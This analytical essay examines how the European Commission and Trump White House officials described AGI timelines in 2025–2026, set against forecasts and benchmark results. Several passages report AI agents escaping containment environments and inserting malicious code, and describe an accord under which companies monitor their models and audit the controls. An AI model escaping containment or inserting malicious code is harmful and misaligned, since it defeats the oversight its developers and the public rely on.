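The signatories had a stronger argument about the Commission's role. It enforces the AI Act, the EU's law on AI, against some of the same companies. According to L'Indipendente, they warned that repeating the companies' claims would make Commission staff less able to assess what AI suppliers told them. This criticism would hold even if the forecast came true. The Commission could have relied instead on Bengio's report, which described the disagreement among experts.

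Shrishak and Birhane's case that the forecast had already distorted policy is weaker. They point to nearly €200 million that the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft for cloud services between 2020 and 2024, before the speech, and to EU plans to triple data centre capacity within five to seven years. Demand for ordinary computing could justify some of the new data centres, though Shrishak and Birhane are right that data centres have drawbacks. Those in Ireland used 22% of the country's electricity in 2024. Shrishak also objected that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the makers of the most capable models, had told national representatives it was seriously considering AGI. A regulator can consider AGI as a precaution without believing that it is close.

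News coverage made the President's claim sound stronger than it was. MLex summarised it as a prediction that AI would "reach" human-level reasoning, which is much bolder than her word, "approach". Combs, in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, described it as a statement about superintelligence, a word she hadn't used in that speech. The LessWrong post *President of European Commission expects human level AI* had similarly overstated the claim in its title months earlier.

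### The Commission's reply

A spokesperson told RTÉ that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the following year, but was saying that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested" (*Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*). The spokesperson added that plans should stay flexible and that responsible planning meant preparing for different scenarios, not guessing the future.

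The denial is literally correct, since von der Leyen had said that AI would approach human reasoning, not match it. But she had predicted this for 2026, and in this answer the Commission's spokesperson neither defended nor withdrew that date, instead making a claim about the past and a general case for planning.

The reply restored the original point of the example. The budget argument needed only the claim that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, and the forecasts of 2020 and 2025 support that claim. If she had said this in May, the signatories would have had little to object to.

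### What happened by October 2026

The deadline is less than three months away. The most striking evidence for the forecast comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive environments in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

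Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness (the software that connects a model to the test), which used features designed by OpenAI to manage the information the model keeps in view. The ARC Prize Foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure because it comes from a harness that is the same for every company. The higher score is arguably a better measure of what a working AI system can do, since people use models with such software, but the lower one is a better measure of how well the model reasons without help.

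OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the test. The ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, although the test has AGI in its name. The Spanish newspaper *Expansión* ran the headline "AGI has arrived" in September, but Marcus disputed that Astra was AGI. Researchers were also divided, with more than a fifth of those in the Cybernews poll saying AGI already existed.

Solving unfamiliar puzzles is part of what people mean by reasoning, and a jump from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months is a large improvement. But it doesn't show that AI can do nearly all cognitive work. In October, OpenAI's agents failed at most of the company's own four-to-eight-hour research tasks, and Metaculus's question on weak AGI was still open.

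The President's forecast can therefore come out true or false depending on the reading.

| Reading of "approach human reasoning" | May 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Near-human scores on some reasoning tests | Already true | True |
| Near-human scores on unfamiliar interactive puzzles | False | Arguably true since September |
| Near-professional success on research tasks of four to eight hours | False | False on OpenAI's own tasks |
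| Nearly all the cognitive work people do | False | Disputed, probably false |

She can't have meant the easiest reading, because OpenAI's o1 and o3 had already met it. The last reading is too strict, because a system that does nearly all cognitive work has done more than approach human reasoning. On the two readings in between, she was arguably right about puzzles and, so far, wrong about sustained work, which is a better result than her critics expected. The judgment about puzzles depends on the date, because in February 2026, the deadline in her Paris speech, the best models would still have failed almost all of the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles.

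A partly correct forecast doesn't show that the Commission had good grounds for it. It also doesn't show that forecasters were wrong to give a similar event a 44% chance, since events with a 44% chance happen often.

### Executives as a source again

In her State of the Union address of 16 September 2026, von der Leyen again relied on the heads of AI companies, but this time she acknowledged it. According to Eunews' *AI and climate* (2026), she told the European Parliament that chief executives thought it was "time to slow down on the self-recursive models" (AI that helps to build better versions of itself) and "to pace the frontier". She added, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too." Amodei had published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, four days earlier, so the phrase almost certainly came from him.

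She also had evidence that didn't depend on the executives' opinions. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) reports that she cited cases of AI agents escaping the environments built to contain them or inserting malicious code. She announced joint work with Canada, Britain and other partners on evaluating advanced models, which could give the Commission its own source of evidence.

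In the same speech, she spoke of "creating the value that AI has not yet delivered" in factories, hospitals and farms. She treated AI as dangerously capable in one field and disappointing in others, which was more specific than her sentence of May 2025.

The signatories' argument about motives applies less easily to a company's call for a slowdown. A company that sells AI usually loses money by slowing down, so such a call is more informative than a boast about what its models will soon achieve. It could still be self-interested, because a leading company might welcome a slowdown that also bound its rivals. The Commission would need independent evidence to tell whether that was the reason.

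## The Trump White House on AGI in 2025 and 2026

Less than three months after von der Leyen's budget speech, two of President Trump's advisers took the opposite position. In August 2025, David Sacks, the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong. Sriram Krishnan, the White House senior policy adviser on AI, wrote that the idea of imminent AGI was "effectively proven wrong". Neither gave a date for AGI or cited a forecast. Unless Krishnan meant within about a year by "imminent", his claim went well beyond what forecasters believed that month. In 2026 the administration began to treat advanced AI as a security risk, and it later renamed the technology "Super Intelligence", but gave no date for AGI either time.

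### What Sacks and Krishnan denied

Sacks published his post on X on Saturday 9 August, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). OpenAI had released GPT-5 two days earlier, and it disappointed many people. The post, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces, opens with "The Doomer narratives were wrong." "Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. According to Sacks, doomers predicted that the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its competitors behind and quickly become a "godlike superintelligence".

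He made three observations against this. The leading models had similar benchmark scores. Companies kept overtaking one another, which he thought should be impossible after one of them had achieved a rapid take-off. Models were also developing separate strengths, such as coding or mathematics, instead of one model becoming good at everything. Later in the post, he added that models could not set their own objectives and that people still had to prompt them and check the results.

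Sacks was therefore rejecting claims about how fast AI would advance and how concentrated power would become. He came closest to addressing the timing of AGI when he called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself" in an aside, but someone can think AGI is overhyped and still expect it in 2032. He also acknowledged that the situation could change.

His evidence supports his claim about concentration better than his claim about speed. If five companies are level, none has a commanding lead, but all five could be improving quickly and reach AGI within months of each other. *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of the kind he was rejecting, also places the take-off in 2027, so close competition in August 2025 is weak evidence about whether the scenario is right.

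In his own post on X that month, Krishnan called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Calling it a harmful distraction is a judgement about policy, but "effectively proven wrong" is a factual claim about timing. He defined neither "imminent" nor "AGI", and said he would write about the subject separately. He was disputing a view that people still held. At the end of August, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, still thought that "powerful AI" could be built by the end of 2026. One disappointing model could not prove that everyone who predicted an early date was wrong.

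### The forecasts and measurements of that month

A copy of Metaculus's harder question from 9 August, the day of Sacks's post, shows that forecasters gave it a 25% chance of resolving by 28 November 2027 and a 50% chance by July 2032. "Effectively proven wrong" must mean a chance close to zero, or 5% on a generous reading. How far Krishnan was from the forecasters depends on what he meant by "imminent".

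If the probability rises in a straight line from zero on the day of the post, the chance within one year is

365 ÷ 841 × 25 ≈ 11%.

The table applies the same method to longer periods. Its last column uses the AI Impacts survey of October 2023, the latest published at the time.

| "Imminent" means within | Metaculus, harder question | AI researchers, machines better at every task |
|---|---|---|
| One year | About 11% | Under 10% |
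| Two years | About 22% | About 10% |
| Five years | About 40% | About 18% |

The straight line probably makes the one-year figure too high, since few forecasters can have expected a system to assemble a model car within months. If Krishnan was talking about the next year, he roughly agreed with the forecasters. If he meant two years, he was more sceptical than they were, and if he meant five, he was more sceptical even than the AI researchers, who were more sceptical than the forecasters. Even Marcus put AGI about 8 to 15 years away at around this time.

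Krishnan was right that informed people were becoming less confident of early AGI, but he treated a modest shift in opinion as a refutation. The Metaculus median had moved later by more than two years since February.

In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected nearly three years between weakly general AI and the first superintelligence, so they too mostly rejected the very fast take-off that Sacks described. That gap would still give a government very little time to prepare.

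METR's measurements of task length showed no sign of a slowdown. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, while its long-run trend implied about an hour and three-quarters by August, so the model that seemed to vindicate the sceptics was slightly ahead of the trend. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* cited METR's graph in reply to Sacks, and argued that OpenAI should have saved the name GPT-5 for a larger advance. Transformer feared that policymakers would now see less need to prepare. Its argument counts against the idea that progress had stalled, but it doesn't show that AGI was imminent, because a model that failed half of all two-hour software tasks was a long way from doing nearly all cognitive work.

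Sacks named one source for part of his argument, the technology investor Balaji Srinivasan. He quoted Srinivasan's prediction of a balance of power between many combinations of people and AI, and borrowed his phrase that AI works "middle-to-middle", with people handling the start and end of a task.

The reassurance also came from people with interests of their own. Sacks was a Silicon Valley investor and Krishnan a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Sacks wrote that a market with many models and specialised applications was "great news for the startup ecosystem", in which venture capitalists invest. The scholars who wrote to von der Leyen discounted AI executives' forecasts because of their profit motive, and the same objection applies to the investors' reassurance.

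### Vance and the *AI 2027* scenario

In a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, Vice President JD Vance said he had "read the paper of the guy that you had on" (quoted by thezvi in *AI #117*). The guest was Daniel Kokotajlo and the paper was *AI 2027*, a forecast of very early AGI in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent before the end of 2027.

Vance did not repeat its date. He expected "a relatively slow pace of change" in the economy and compared AI to the cash machine, which he said had left the United States with more bank tellers than before. He thought truck drivers might work better hours and earn more. thezvi objected that the comparison depends on people moving into new work. It fails if AI can do that work too, and AGI, as defined here, could do nearly all desk jobs, new and old. Vance's view of jobs therefore makes sense only if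 AGI is some way off, and it is the closest he came in the interview to stating an expectation about timing.

Vance was much less relaxed about security. He told Douthat, "We could wake up very soon in a world where there is no cybersecurity." When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

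That dilemma is central to *AI 2027*, and Vance may have taken it from there. But American officials worried about competition with China long before the scenario appeared, so the resemblance is weak evidence that he did. He could also have read the scenario closely and rejected its timing. The interview does show that a forecast can reach the vice president without changing what he says about dates.

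### The Action Plan and the case for light regulation

*America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), the administration's main policy document on AI, came out between Vance's interview and Sacks's post. It opens with a statement by Trump that AI and similar technologies could "reshape the global balance of power" and that the United States must keep its technological dominance. The statement doesn't mention AGI. According to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policies, the plan's priorities include data centres, chip manufacturing, tests of AI models, national security assessments, biosecurity and research into how models reach their answers. These would all be useful even if AGI were twenty years away, though more urgent if it were three, so they don't show whether the White House expected AGI sooner or later than forecasters did. They do show that the White House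 took some dangers of advanced models seriously a month before the August posts.

Trump White House officials had several reasons for regulating AI lightly, few of which concerned when AGI would arrive. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vance warned that excessive regulation might kill the industry just as it was taking off. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that he also suspected that companies asking for regulation wanted to crush future competitors. Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House science office, complained that international efforts to govern AI kept up "a general atmosphere of fear".

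Sacks also worried about government, and in his August post he called an alliance of corporate and state power the most likely bad outcome, because officials could use safety rules to censor people. He argued that having several strong companies would make this harder. In November 2025 he claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI (Fortune, 2025), and in January 2026 he warned that pessimism could cause the United States to lose the AI race (Fortune, 2026). Even if donors did fund much of the alarm, that would not be evidence about how soon AGI will arrive.

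Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety testing on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, and issued his replacement three days later, more than six months before GPT-5 was released. The August posts therefore can't have caused the policy, though they may have helped to defend it.

The argument about China doesn't require AGI to be distant either. An official who wants to win the AI race with China can favour light regulation whether AGI is coming in 2028 or 2045. The congressional commission had used the same rivalry to argue for a crash programme to build AGI.

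The weakest step in Krishnan's argument was from "not imminent" to "a distraction". His denial that AGI is imminent is easiest to defend over about a year, but laws, institutions and export controls take longer than that to set up and last for many years. Forecasters who gave AGI about a 40% chance within five years had as much reason to want preparation after GPT-5 as before it.

### The response to Mythos

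In May 2026, American officials were discussing a formal government review of new AI models, an idea the administration had once mocked. Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, attributes the change to Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding ways to break into computer systems that the government considered it a national security risk. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 120 companies access to the model instead of 50.

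Besides security, the administration said it was concerned that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve government customers, which Anthropic denied. Meanwhile, the administration was defending in court its attempt to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over how the Pentagon could use the company's models. The new arrangements also covered other companies' models. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give early access to their models to a centre in the Commerce Department, formerly the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had renamed the institute in June 2025, complaining that officials had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation.

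Trump signed an order on advanced AI around the start of June. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, he acknowledged that advanced AI brought "new national security considerations" and praised his administration for refusing to burden the industry with regulation. AGORA's machine-generated summary, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, lists a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity and classified tests of AI models among the order's measures.

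Krishnan helped broker the early-access agreements before he left at the end of June, according to The Next Web's *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down from the White House*. That doesn't contradict his August 2025 post, because a model can be dangerous in the hands of a hacker and still be unable to do most of the cognitive work people do. The Government Office for Science doubted in 2023 that AGI was the right thing to forecast for the same reason.

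A change in AGI forecasts also probably doesn't explain the new policy. The White House acted on evidence about one field, before Metaculus forecasters brought their dates forward after July. Officials had evidently raised their estimate of what existing models could do. They could reasonably have expected AGI sooner as well, but the June order and the early-access agreements don't show that they did. Vance's warning about cybersecurity a year earlier was a better guide to the administration's policy than anything its officials wrote about AGI.

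### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September, after the heads of AI companies warned that the technology could escape control, Trump and several of those executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists its four commitments: each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and make sure they don't hack into other systems, set up an internal team to check that these controls work, have an outside auditor assess them, and appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the process.

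The clause about hacking seems to be a reaction to incidents like those von der Leyen had cited two weeks earlier. RedState's writer, who had worked in regulated industries for 30 years, noticed that the accord set no standards for the audits. Auditors will be able to report whether a company's controls work as the company intended, but they have no common standard for judging whether the controls are good enough. None of the four commitments depends on when AGI arrives.

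### From "AI" to "Super Intelligence"

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reports that the new term covers whatever American law already calls artificial intelligence, namely machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. This definition would seem to include a program that recommends films. In AI research, superintelligence usually means a system that surpasses people at almost everything, so the order could be mistaken for an announcement that AI has gone beyond AGI.

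Public relations explain the change better than a new forecast does. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* describes it as an attempt to improve the technology's image and cites a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter limits on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. Trump told reporters that "Artificial Intelligence is like fake news".

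The order's stated purpose goes a little further than its definition. It describes today's systems as increasingly representing "a new era of Super Intelligence", which is at least a claim that they are improving quickly. Trump also asked his science adviser to propose a new legal definition. If Congress adopted one that required machines to outperform people, official use of the term would begin to indicate a level of capability.

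Many American documents that mention superintelligence are about something else. One example is the Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force, announced on 5 November, whose work requires nothing more advanced than existing AI. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it coordinates investigations and lawsuits, and deals with the misuse of AI by foreign states, organised criminals and fraudsters.

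### Whether expectations changed

On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". In KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), Clayton calls the technology a national security issue but rejects a pause, because other countries would continue to develop it. Vance gave much the same reason in May 2025, though with more doubt. Clayton also told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". The administration's thinking on this point seems to have changed very little.

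Vance's own later remarks were about how people use AI. In September 2026 he told a Christian podcaster that he saw "some really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around certain uses of it. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) connects this with his unease about treating AI as a person. He had told Douthat in 2025 that he worried about teenagers forming relationships with chatbots.

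Sacks's position changed the most. By September 2026 he was no longer czar and was co-chair of the President's council of science advisers. KUNR reports that he backed Sam Altman and Dario Amodei's warnings and the idea of a slowdown, and told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Thirteen months earlier he had declared the doomers wrong. He had probably come to think that AI was advancing faster, or was more dangerous, than he had supposed. But his call for companies to slow down voluntarily is consistent with his old dislike of government control, and he gave no new expectation for AGI.

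Part of Sacks's original argument has held up, since no company has left all the others behind and rivals signed the same accord. His dismissal of self-improving AI looks weaker. The AI-driven acceleration that METR found at Anthropic is far from a runaway take-off, but it is an early form of the process he said wasn't happening.

Krishnan was right that AGI would not arrive within a year, at least by Metaculus's criteria. Metaculus's harder question on AGI was still open in October 2026. But by then its forecasters' median date for AGI was only about four years away, and few of them would have called early AGI a distraction.

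The administration may soon have to be more specific. Clayton's group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and how the federal government should respond, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. If the period began with Trump's announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027. It could give a probability that AI will do most cognitive work by a stated year, which Sacks, Krishnan and Vance did not give in their 2025 statements.
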